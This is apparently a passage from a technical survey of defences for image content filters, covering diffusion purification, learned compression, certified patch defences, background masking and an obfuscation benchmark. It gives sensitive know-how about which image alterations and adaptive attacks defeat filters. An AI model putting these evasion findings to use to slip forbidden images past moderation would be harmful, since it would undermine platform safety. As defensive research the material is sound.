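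Diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model, is hard to test because it is random and takes many steps. The usual shortcut is to approximate the gradient by assuming that the preprocessing T leaves the picture unchanged, so T(x) = x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this fails for diffusion purification. The assumption works well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean picture, but a diffusion model makes larger changes even to clean pictures, so the approximate gradient no longer matches its behaviour.

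The alternative is to compute the exact gradient through every step, which normally means keeping every intermediate result in memory. The original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, used an approximation that needs less memory and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) save only the image at each step and recompute the rest as needed, so memory use stays about the same however many steps there are. They tested purifiers in front of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and averaged each gradient over 20 draws.

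| Purifier | Runs per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model of the kind DiffPure uses | 1 | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| Same | 50, averaged | 93.33% | 42.75% |
| Diffusion model with separate denoising steps | 50, averaged | 92.94% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based model, an older kind of generative model | 50, averaged | 85.69% | 6.08% |

Attacking with the exact gradient lowered DiffPure's score to at least 25 percentage points below the reported figure. Averaging 50 runs helped on clean images, where it cancelled occasional bad reconstructions, but slightly reduced robust accuracy for the first model. When Du and colleagues ran an earlier attack on that model and averaged 50 runs, it scored 61.57%, so the choice of attack accounted for nearly 19 points of apparent robustness.

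*FlowPure* (2025), which proposes its own purifier, also found that robust accuracy fell under its strongest attack, to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100. It concluded that none of the purifiers it tested, including its own, was practical in that setting.

Randomness accounts for part of the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the defence. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a test in which the attacker also controlled for the random noise, and robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. A platform can fix the noise for each file to stop uploaders from retrying until a picture passes, but this works only as long as the noise stays secret.

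Purifiers are even weaker against smooth changes. The DiffBreak attack spreads its changes over large areas, guided by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people rather than by the standard per-pixel budget. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced accuracy to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers, although *TARO*'s own purifier did better. Many visible obfuscations, such as tints and shadows, also change large areas smoothly, so this test is closer than the per-pixel tests to what a content filter faces.

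*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025), however, reports that purification beat adversarially trained networks on perturbations built from coarse and fine image patterns, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Such a comparison supports purification only if the attack took the purifier into account. Using the same attack on both kinds of defence is not enough either. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and that PGD with averaged gradients is a stronger test for them. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training.

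### Compression that invents realistic detail

JPEG compression fails once the attacker accounts for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested preprocessing on web pages that AI agents read as images. An adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops are far larger than the sampling error.

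Learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress images, raised hopes of a better defence. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, ELIC and HiFiC, with JPEG on ten easy ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 behind any of the three codecs kept at least 96% accuracy under an attack at 8/255 made without knowledge of the codec. When the attack used gradients through the codec, accuracy fell to 21% with JPEG, 28% with ELIC and 20% with HiFiC. Compressing and decompressing a picture several times gave a stronger defence.

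The same group withdrew that claim after testing it again. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied JPEG compression 50 times in a row. Accuracy was 67.92% under an attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% under one that computed them through a single round. The repeated compression had made the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the classifier more robust.

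Their main finding concerns *realism*, meaning how closely the restored pictures resemble natural ones as a group. Strong compression discards the exact texture of leaves on a tree. A codec trained for realism fills in plausible leaves, while one trained only to stay close to the original produces a blur. Two codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have a setting that changes the realism while the rest of the system stays the same. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255. The last column shows the result under the strongest of several adaptive attacks, though MRIC was tested against fewer of them.

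| Codec | Clean accuracy | Non-adaptive attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC, similar to Hyperprior but trained for realism | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 51.04% | 26.68% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 59.28% | 39.00% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% |
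| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 34.50% |

Realism helped in every pair. Part of the gain comes from better clean accuracy, but the share of correct answers that remained correct under attack also rose, from 35% to 56% for CRDR. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures stay close to the classifier's training data, and that the invented detail masks the attacker's changes.

Testing with a single attack can make a defence look far more robust than it is, as happened with Hyperprior. When PGD took gradients through the codec, accuracy was 78.84%, no lower than on clean images. Replacing the gradient with random numbers gave about the same result, so the real gradient contained no useful information. The testers then trained a second network to imitate the codec and used that network's gradient instead, which reduced accuracy to below 1%.

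The results for realistic codecs also depend on how long the attack runs, and most of the figures come from ten-step attacks. On a sample of 5,000 images, CRDR's score with high realism fell by nearly half as the attack lengthened, from 36.10% after ten steps of PGD to 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. This was still higher than its score with low realism, which was 7.68% after 400 steps.

Räber and colleagues say that CRDR still has some obfuscated gradients, and they present its resistance as a challenge for future attacks. They left out diffusion-based codecs, which are the most realistic, because of the computation required. They also did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds.

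### The two families side by side

The next table gives results for purification, learned compression and adversarial training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks come from RobustBench and from Bartoldson and colleagues. The ImageNet figures come from Räber and colleagues, who took the diffusion purification figures from a 2023 evaluation by Lee and Kim.

| Data and budget | Defence | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
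|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Diffusion purification, 50 runs | PGD variant, averaged gradients | 93.33% | 42.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | AutoAttack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | AutoAttack | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DiffPure | PGD | 75.48% | 38.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | PGD | 66.21% | 42.15% |
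| ImageNet, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism | PGD, 400 steps | 62.02% | 19.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | PGD | 62.42% | 33.20% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, ConvNeXt-L, 2023 | PGD | 77.66% | 60.32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, Swin-L, 2024 | PGD | 78.98% | 65.12% |

Diffusion purification is about as robust as early adversarial training and has better clean accuracy. Recent adversarially trained networks match it on clean images and are more robust by about 30 points on CIFAR-10 and over 20 on ImageNet. The comparison is a little unfair to purification, because the recent networks are larger and trained on far more data, whereas a purifier can protect a classifier the platform already has.

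A stronger attack might widen the gap. Räber and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 against a shortened version of Lee and Kim's purifier, and estimate that accuracy fell to about 20%. They used only 64 images because each took about 90 minutes on an A100, an expensive data-centre processor. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as robust just because attacking it is slow, since the harmful changes exist however long they take to find. Needing 90 minutes of processor time per picture would deter many uploaders, but they could try a banner or a tint instead.

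Speed is a problem for the defender too. Lee and Kim's purifier needed over an hour for 100 images on a consumer graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR and half a second for the classifier.

Combining preprocessing with adversarial training did not work for small perturbations. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench. At 4/255, every network became less robust, by 3.9 to 6.0 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.7 points. The codec may remove details that these networks have learned to rely on, or the networks may be too specialised in images with either no noise or exactly the noise that PGD produces. This fits the results for PixelDefend and mixup inference. Background masks were an exception in Vaishnavi and colleagues' tests, where they greatly improved adversarially trained networks, but the attacker could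 not affect those masks.

### Preprocessing with a guarantee

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) instead gives a provable guarantee against an attacker who can make any change within one small area of the picture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how PatchCleanser works and adapts it to German road signs.

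The defence uses a fixed grid of square masks, large enough that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. If patches are p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, a width of p + s − 1 is enough. For 32 × 32 images, Saxena and colleagues allow a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and use 36 masks, each 9 × 9. The classifier then works in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
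2. If they disagree, find the majority label. For each mask that gave a different label, add every other mask in turn and classify again. If all these second-round labels match the first label from that mask, return it.
3. If no mask passes this check, return the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under any one mask and any pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, some mask M hides it entirely. The patched picture under M is then identical to the clean picture under M, so its first-round label is correct. If all the first-round labels agree, they are therefore all correct.

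If the first-round labels disagree, any mask that gave a wrong label will fail the second-round check, because adding M, the mask that hides the patch, brings back the correct label. If M is in the minority, it passes the check because every pair containing M hides the patch, and the system returns its correct label. If M is in the majority, the majority label is correct. The system therefore returns the correct label in every case, whatever the patch contains and however much the attacker knows.

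*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that satisfy the condition. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations of one or two masks, and a mistake on any of them loses the image its certificate. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the defence certified only 4.8% of road signs. Speed limit signs differ only in the digits at the centre, which a single mask can hide. In a smaller network, masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but the four central masks caused errors on 50 to 59%.

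Saxena and colleagues changed only the training, not the defence. They covered every training image with a random pair of the defence's masks, and half the time they drew one of the two from the central part of the grid. The results are for 2,000 test images, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with a patch, no defence | Accuracy with a patch and defence |
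|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Training raised certified accuracy more than twelvefold but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4 points. With normal training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy on patched images because the network could not classify masked images reliably. The patch results come from a non-adaptive attack on the undefended classifier, so a better attack might lower the 85.7% accuracy on patched images, but no patch of the permitted size can lower it below 60.0% on these test images. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and did not test printed stickers.

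For a content filter, the main limit is the size of the patch. On a picture 224 pixels wide, 2.4% of the area is a square about 35 pixels wide. A logo in a corner might fit, but a banner, a border, text across the frame or a second sticker elsewhere does not. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the subject. The classifier also has to run at least 36 times for each upload, and up to 666 times when the labels disagree.

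### What a fair test of background masks requires

PatchCleanser's proof relies on masks whose positions do not depend on the picture. A background mask does depend on it, and this gives the attacker a second way to influence the classifier. Suppose that a change δ to a pixel x, together with the changes elsewhere in the picture, moves the mask value from m to m′. With a fill colour c, the classifier's input at that pixel changes by:

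m′ · δ + (m′ − m) · (x − c)

The first part is the attacker's change, which the budget limits to ε. The second part does not contain δ, so the budget does not limit it directly. For example, if the background is filled with black and a small change elsewhere moves the mask so that a background pixel with a brightness of 0.9 counts as subject, the classifier's input at that pixel jumps from 0 to about 0.9, almost 29 times a budget of 8/255. If a subject pixel drops out of the mask, the classifier receives black in its place. An oracle mask keeps m′ equal to m, so tests with oracle masks leave out the second part.

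A predicted mask can hide this weakness from a careless tester, just as rounding can. Developers usually make a hard mask by thresholding the segmenter's confidence, which amounts to rounding it to 0 or 1, so the mask's gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD run straight through the system will then attack the subject's pixels without targeting the mask, and the result will look much like one with an oracle mask.

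An adaptive test of background suppression therefore has to meet several conditions:

1. The attacker may change any pixel, background included, and the system predicts a new mask for every altered picture.
2. The attack uses the segmenter's confidence in place of the hard mask when it computes gradients, and averages over any random choices, such as a random fill colour.
3. The tester tries more than one goal. These include fooling the classifier directly, shrinking the mask until the subject disappears, enlarging it to let the background back in, and drawing it to the wrong object.
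4. The attack covers the complete system, with its object detector, its choice of region and whatever it does when it finds no subject.
5. The tester also runs a search that uses only the system's answers. It represents real uploaders better, and if it beats the gradient-based attack, the gradient is misleading.
6. For each picture, the result counts as robust only if every attack fails. The set of attacks should include the non-adaptive one and an attack on the subject's pixels alone.
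7. More steps and larger budgets should keep lowering accuracy until the attack always succeeds.

None of the earlier experiments with masks or boxes meets these conditions. The attacks on SAM 3 that Zhou and colleagues describe suggest that a background mask could do badly in such a test. In the earlier hypothetical example, the classifier was right 85% of the time when the mask was usable and 20% when it was not. If an attack left usable masks on only 5% of pictures, accuracy would be about 23%, compared with 60% for the same classifier on the same obfuscated pictures with no mask at all.

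A fair comparison also needs to test an adversarially trained classifier on the same pictures, with and without the mask, using the strongest attack the tester can find for each system. Attacks that limit how much each pixel changes cover only part of what an uploader can do, so the tests should also include visible edits, with the tester choosing the colour, size and position that do the most damage to the mask.

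## Training on obfuscated images, and how adversarial training fares against them

The benchmark of Stimberg and colleagues applies 22 obfuscations to ImageNet photographs. The obfuscations resemble alterations that the team, which included members of Google's ad safety group, had seen people use against Google's image filters. Developers may train on 19 of the obfuscations. The other three, called *held-out obfuscations*, are reserved for testing how accurately a classifier labels images altered in ways it wasn't trained on.

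The table describes all 22 obfuscations. Its last two columns give the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained only on clean photographs and the other on clean photographs and 19 of the obfuscations.

| Obfuscation | Effect on the picture | Clean training | Training on the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it unaltered | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Colour noise blocks | Shifts one colour channel by a random amount in each block | 24.7% | 96.1% |
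| Halftoning | Redraws it in dots, squares, zigzags or scattered pixels | 17.8% | 91.0% |
| Inverted lines | Inverts the colours of every other stripe | 37.4% | 96.9% |
| Line shift | Slides alternate stripes in opposite directions | 31.8% | 95.2% |
| Perspective transform | Shrinks and tilts it on a black background | 59.0% | 91.9% |
| Rotated blocks | Cuts it into blocks and moves the quarters of each block around | 24.9% | 95.3% |
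| Rotation | Turns it and fills the gaps with black | 59.4% | 94.3% |
| Swirl | Twists it around a point | 66.8% | 93.8% |
| Wavy colour warp | Bends it into waves and changes the hue | 44.1% | 96.2% |
| Blurred surround | Shrinks it and places it on a blurred copy of itself | 58.4% | 91.5% |
| High-contrast border | Lowers its contrast and adds a border of random pixels | 41.4% | 94.5% |
| Photo composition | Shrinks it and places it on another photograph | 62.2% | 93.3% |
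| Icon overlay | Covers it with a grid of half-transparent icons | 14.5% | 96.1% |
| Image overlay | Covers it with a half-transparent photograph | 58.6% | 94.5% |
| Interleaving | Alternates its stripes with those of another photograph | 11.3% | 95.5% |
| Text overlay | Repeats a piece of text across it | 18.8% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial patches | Shrinks it and puts computed patches in the corners | 63.1% | 97.1% |
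| Style transfer | Repaints it in the style of a classical painting | 51.3% | 95.3% |
| Texturising | Repaints it with the texture of another photograph | 39.7% | 95.7% |
| Colour pattern overlay (held out) | Turns it grey and covers it with a coloured pattern | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Low-contrast triangles (held out) | Lowers the contrast by different amounts in three areas | 12.6% | 16.7% |
| Perspective composition (held out) | Fits it into another photograph, for example as a phone screen | 51.6% | 56.4% |

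The pictures show everyday things instead of forbidden material, and the classifier sorts them into 16 broad classes, such as bear, boat, chair and dog. Strong obfuscations would make ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes too hard even for people, who struggle to tell apart the more than 100 dog breeds among them in clear photographs.

To set the strength of each obfuscation, Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most damaged the performance of one large convolutional network from the Big Transfer (BiT) family. They then looked at 50 examples and chose weaker settings if more than two were unrecognisable. This procedure may make BiT networks look worse than other networks. The final settings vary randomly between images and are not adjusted to the classifier under test, so the attacks are non-adaptive.

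### A score that requires three correct answers

The benchmark's main score counts a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all three held-out obfuscations, because uploaders may try several alterations.

This is much stricter than an average. Suppose a classifier scores 70%, 60% and 40% on the three separately. The joint score can't exceed 40%, the lowest of them. It can be as low as zero, because the three sets of errors cover 30%, 40% and 60% of the pictures, more than enough to include every picture at least once. In general, for accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃:

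max(0, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2) ≤ joint score ≤ min(a₁, a₂, a₃)

If the errors were independent, the joint score in the example would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 16.8%. Real classifiers do somewhat better than that calculation would suggest, because their errors tend to fall on the same pictures. The best pretrained network, a vision transformer called ViT-B/8, scored 86.6%, 89.3% and 71.5%. Its joint score would have been 55.3% if its errors were independent, but it was 61.9%.

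The score also gives each of the 16 classes equal weight. Without this weighting, a classifier that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%. Removing it also changes the ranking. The largest CLIP model tested falls from 55.5% to 28.8%, while ViT-B/8 falls only to 59.2%, just behind the largest ConvNeXt at 59.3%.

A perfect score is probably unattainable, since a few pictures are unrecognisable. To estimate a realistic ceiling, Stimberg and colleagues combined ViT-B/8 with CLIP and counted an altered picture as correctly classified if either model got it right. The joint score was 80.4%, and they consider results above 80% achievable.

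### How far training on obfuscations carries over

Half of the training images were clean, and the other half contained equal shares of the 19 obfuscations. After this training, the ResNet-50 reached at least 91% on every obfuscation it had trained on and lost no accuracy on clean images. A platform that discovers a new obfuscation can therefore expect to handle it by making its own obfuscated images and retraining, as long as uploaders keep using the same obfuscation.

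Protection was much weaker against obfuscations left out of training. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points on the colour pattern overlay but by only 4 or 5 on the other two. The joint score rose from 3.4% to 7.4%, so an uploader who tried all three would still get a wrong label for more than nine in ten images.

How much training on obfuscated images helps against a given obfuscation depends on whether the training included a similar one. Stimberg and colleagues tested this by leaving one obfuscation out of training at a time. These runs used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, so the numbers differ from those in the first table.

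| Obfuscation left out | Clean training | Training on the other 18 | Training on all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted lines | 26.8% | 85.6% | 91.6% |
| Line shift | 34.1% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Blurred surround | 37.7% | 68.2% | 80.6% |
| Photo composition | 34.1% | 54.3% | 83.9% |
| Text overlay | 20.1% | 47.0% | 89.3% |
| High-contrast border | 11.9% | 37.6% | 80.9% |
| Icon overlay | 13.9% | 19.5% | 87.8% |

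A network trained on other striped images classified images with inverted lines well. Overlaid icons still caused almost as many errors as before, even though the training included overlays of text and photographs.

The benefit can also be larger in one direction than the other. Training only on photo composition (along with clean pictures) raised accuracy on the blurred surround from 37.7% to 70.2%. Training only on the blurred surround raised accuracy on photo composition from 34.1% to 43.7%. Photo composition may be harder to learn because it introduces unrelated objects, whereas the blurred surround repeats the colours of the original picture.

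Adding more obfuscations to the training set soon brought diminishing returns. When Stimberg and colleagues added them one by one, starting with the most useful, the joint score rose from 1.5% to 3.7% after two and was 4.5% after all 19. The score varied by about a point between runs, so most of the later additions had no measurable effect. Accuracy on a held-out obfuscation rose mainly when the training set included a related one. Adding halftoning alone, for example, raised accuracy on the colour pattern overlay from 10.7% to 29.1%.

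Training on the obfuscations also slightly improved accuracy on eight other variants of ImageNet. The largest gain was on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, mostly on heavy noise. The training did not protect against small-perturbation attacks.

### Larger models and data augmentation

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of training obfuscations. Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 pretrained models, all from 2023 or earlier, without further training. The table compares the best model from each family with networks they trained themselves.

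| Network | Trained on the 19? | Colour pattern overlay | Low-contrast triangles | Perspective composition | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | No | 62.8% | 22.6% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | No | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | No | 82.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 53.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 76.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 55.5% |
| ViT-B/8 | No | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 61.9% |
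| ResNet-200 | Yes | 48.4% | 19.5% | 37.9% | 6.6% |
| ViT-B/16, own training | No | 57.5% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 30.7% |
| ViT-B/16, own training | Yes | 84.6% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 57.7% |

ViT-B/8 had trained on none of the obfuscations, yet it scored more than nine times as high as a ResNet-200 that had trained on 19 of them. Within a model family, larger models generally did better. Smaller patches also helped transformers, raising the joint score from 14.4% with patches 32 pixels wide to 42.9% with 16 and 61.9% with 8. Smaller patches make the network slower because it processes more of them.

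Good networks still benefited from training on obfuscations. The ViT-B/16 nearly doubled its joint score, and its accuracy on all 19 training obfuscations exceeded 92%. Almost all of its improvement came from the colour pattern and the triangles, while it gained only 2 points on perspective composition. Stimberg and colleagues did not train the stronger ViT-B/8 in this way, so it is unknown how far the gains from a stronger network and from training on obfuscations add up.

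More pretraining data helped some networks. The largest BiT network scored 8.9% after training on the standard ImageNet collection and 22.7% after first training on ImageNet-21K, which is roughly ten times as large. The base version of ConvNeXt did not improve, scoring 42.2% without the larger collection and 40.2% with it. The ViT-B/16 gained less than 2 points.

Developers also use *data augmentation*, which alters training pictures at random to make a network less dependent on particular details. MixUp, the most effective of the seven methods tested, blends two training pictures and their labels:

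new picture = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

new label = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the pictures show a dog and a boat, the network should output 70% dog and 30% boat. This blend looks much like a half-transparent overlay, so training on these blends helps with overlays. Compared with ordinary colour changes, MixUp raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on image overlays from 58.8% to 88.3% and on text overlays from 17.9% to 61.5%.

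MixUp used only clean photographs, but its joint score of 8.7% was at least as good as the 7.4% from training on all 19 obfuscations. However, it reduced accuracy on adversarial patches from 61.1% to 22.7%. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, was the best method for photo composition (80.4%). AugMix, one of the strongest methods against natural damage, nearly doubled accuracy on the low-contrast triangles but did not improve accuracy on perspective composition.

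The ViT-B/16 training included MixUp and CutMix, while the ResNets had only random crops and colour changes. Some of the transformer's apparent advantage may therefore come from the difference in augmentation.

Four algorithms designed to handle changes between training and test conditions did no better than standard training. Three of them use a record of which obfuscation each training picture contains and encourage the network to learn features that work across all the obfuscations. The fourth trains a second time with extra weight on the pictures the network got wrong. Their joint scores ranged from 4.7% to 5.4%, compared with 5.4% for standard training.

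### Adversarial training makes most obfuscations more effective

Stimberg and colleagues then added adversarial training to the ResNet-50. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and two PGD steps per training attack. One network started from clean images and another from a mixture of clean and obfuscated images.

| Test | Clean pictures, normal training | Clean pictures, adversarial training | Obfuscated pictures, normal training | Obfuscated pictures, adversarial training |
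|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.2% | 96.2% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Colour pattern overlay | 12.3% | 10.9% | 43.0% | 31.2% |
| Low-contrast triangles | 12.6% | 10.9% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Perspective composition | 51.6% | 34.5% | 56.4% | 36.5% |
| Joint score | 3.4% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 4.6% |

Every held-out result fell. Scores varied by about 1 or 2 points between training runs, so a drop of that size could be chance, but the drops of 17 and 20 points on perspective composition are too large to be explained that way.

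Results were more mixed for the other 19 obfuscations. Adversarial training on clean images lowered accuracy on them by about 6 points on average, but accuracy on individual obfuscations varied widely, with changes of 30 points in both directions.

| Obfuscation | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy colour warp | 44.1% | 73.7% |
| Rotated blocks | 24.9% | 45.9% |
| Text overlay | 18.8% | 30.1% |
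| Halftoning | 17.8% | 25.6% |
| Photo composition | 62.2% | 41.1% |
| Blurred surround | 58.4% | 37.0% |
| Rotation | 59.4% | 32.0% |
| Adversarial patches | 63.1% | 33.9% |
| Perspective transform | 59.0% | 26.4% |
| High-contrast border | 41.4% | 8.5% |

Adversarial training also produced smaller gains on icon overlays, interleaving and line shifts. When the network had trained on the obfuscations too, adversarial training lowered accuracy on all 19, by 2.5 to 22 points. A platform that already trains on known obfuscations would therefore lose accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar ones if it added adversarial training.

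Earlier research had found that adversarial training can help with natural damage such as noise. Stimberg and colleagues explain their different result by noting that obfuscations often change a picture drastically. This is a good reason to expect no benefit, but it does not explain why adversarial training did harm, or why it helped with the wavy colour warp, which is also a drastic change.

The size of the subject may partly explain these results. Of the six obfuscations with the largest losses, all but rotation shrink the original picture, as does perspective composition. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint details, and a small subject may have few others. The obfuscations with the largest gains mostly disturb fine texture and leave the subject at its usual size. A test on shrunken but otherwise unaltered pictures would show whether this explanation is right.

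The experiment covers only one budget, one kind of network and a weak training attack. A smaller budget might do less harm, as it does for clean accuracy, and the large transformers that hold the current robustness records may behave differently from a ResNet-50. Stimberg and colleagues kept the obfuscation code private to avoid helping uploaders, but they released the altered images, so developers can run the same test on any of the robust networks in RobustBench.

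### Where a mask could help

The benchmark tested no preprocessing defence, so it does not directly compare cleaning the picture with training the classifier. But its figures imply a limit on how much background removal could achieve. Of the three held-out obfuscations, only perspective composition places most of the alteration outside the original picture. The colour pattern and the triangles also cover the subject.

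If masking and cropping completely solved perspective composition for the ViT-B/16 trained on obfuscations, without affecting the other two results, its joint score would depend only on the 84.6% for the colour pattern and the 90.4% for the triangles. The score would rise from 57.7% to between 75.0% and 84.6%. Under the same assumption, the ResNet-50's joint score could not exceed 16.7%, because the model would still misclassify most images with triangles.

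This makes background removal most promising as an addition to a classifier that can already handle overlays and colour changes. Training on obfuscations also helped the transformer least on perspective composition. But the segmenter would still have to find a subject that is small, tilted and perhaps partly covered.

Some of the errors suggest that removing the surroundings would help in other cases too. A normally trained ResNet-50 labelled many perspective-transformed pictures as clocks, perhaps because a small picture on a black background looks like a clock on a wall. It also labelled many texturised pictures as elephants, possibly because some of the textures are grey and look like elephant skin. A mask could remove the black background but not a texture on the subject.

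### Swapping backgrounds during training

A platform can also use segmentation to make training pictures and leave it out of the deployed filter. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, from June 2026, does this in five steps:

1. People mark which patches of a few hundred training pictures belong to the subject.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these examples and marks the subject in all the other training pictures.
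3. The system cuts out each subject and uses an image-generating network to fill the hole it leaves in the background.
4. During training, it resizes, rotates and moves each subject, then pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.
5. The classifier learns to give the label of the subject, whatever the background.

The new picture is made with the same formula as background suppression, but with a real scene instead of the blank fill. Each class supplies backgrounds equally often, so the background no longer indicates the label. For instance, if most waterbirds in the original photographs are on water, the new pictures show them on land about half the time.

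*Automated Background Swapping* argues against masking uploads instead, because the masks would have to be reliable on every new picture and would add computation each time. An uploader also has no mask to attack, as with Tong and colleagues' training method. The separate detector is about 30 times smaller than SAM 3, and SAM 3 might do poorly on specialised images unlike those it was trained on.

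The tests use pictures whose backgrounds suggest the wrong label. In Waterbirds, the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 5% of the training pictures show birds in mismatched surroundings, and the harder version of the test removes these pictures from training. Spawrious is a similar test with four dog breeds, and Spurious Vehicles is one with four kinds of vehicle. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of subject and background. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also alters backgrounds in training, but it needs a full mask for every picture.

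| Test | Normal training | Chang and colleagues | Background swapping | CLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, harder version | 33.4% | 79.1% | 92.2% | 31.5% | 70.6% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% | 72.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
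| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

Background swapping almost tripled the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, using hand-made labels for only 287 pictures. It did not improve accuracy on the easiest dog test, where normal training already did well. The last two columns show general-purpose models that were not trained on the task. One of them, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, was instructed to ignore the background, and its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction. Both models beat background swapping on the harder dog tests but not on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping* suggests that they had seen many dog photographs before.

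MixUp, combined with CutMix and random colour changes, cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 33.4% to 15.9%, perhaps because the blended images made the classifier rely even more on the background. An augmentation that protects against overlays can therefore make a filter easier to mislead with a chosen background.

Marking too few patches as subject reduced accuracy sharply, while marking too many reduced it only slightly. A mask that is too small cuts off part of the bird and may leave that part in the background, where it later appears beneath a different bird. The choice of fill mattered less, because filling the missing area with the picture's average colour instead of using the image-generating network lowered accuracy by only a few points.

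None of these tests includes an obfuscation or an optimised attack. The misleading backgrounds also came from the same kinds of scene as the training backgrounds, whereas an uploader can choose any picture as a background. In Stimberg and colleagues' results, training on photo composition, which used only ten background photographs, raised accuracy on perspective composition from 29.8% to just 36.3%, which gives some reason for caution. Background swapping draws on thousands of scenes, so it may carry over better. A platform could add more backgrounds from outside its own collection, but it would have to leave out any category in which the setting helps decide whether a picture is forbidden.
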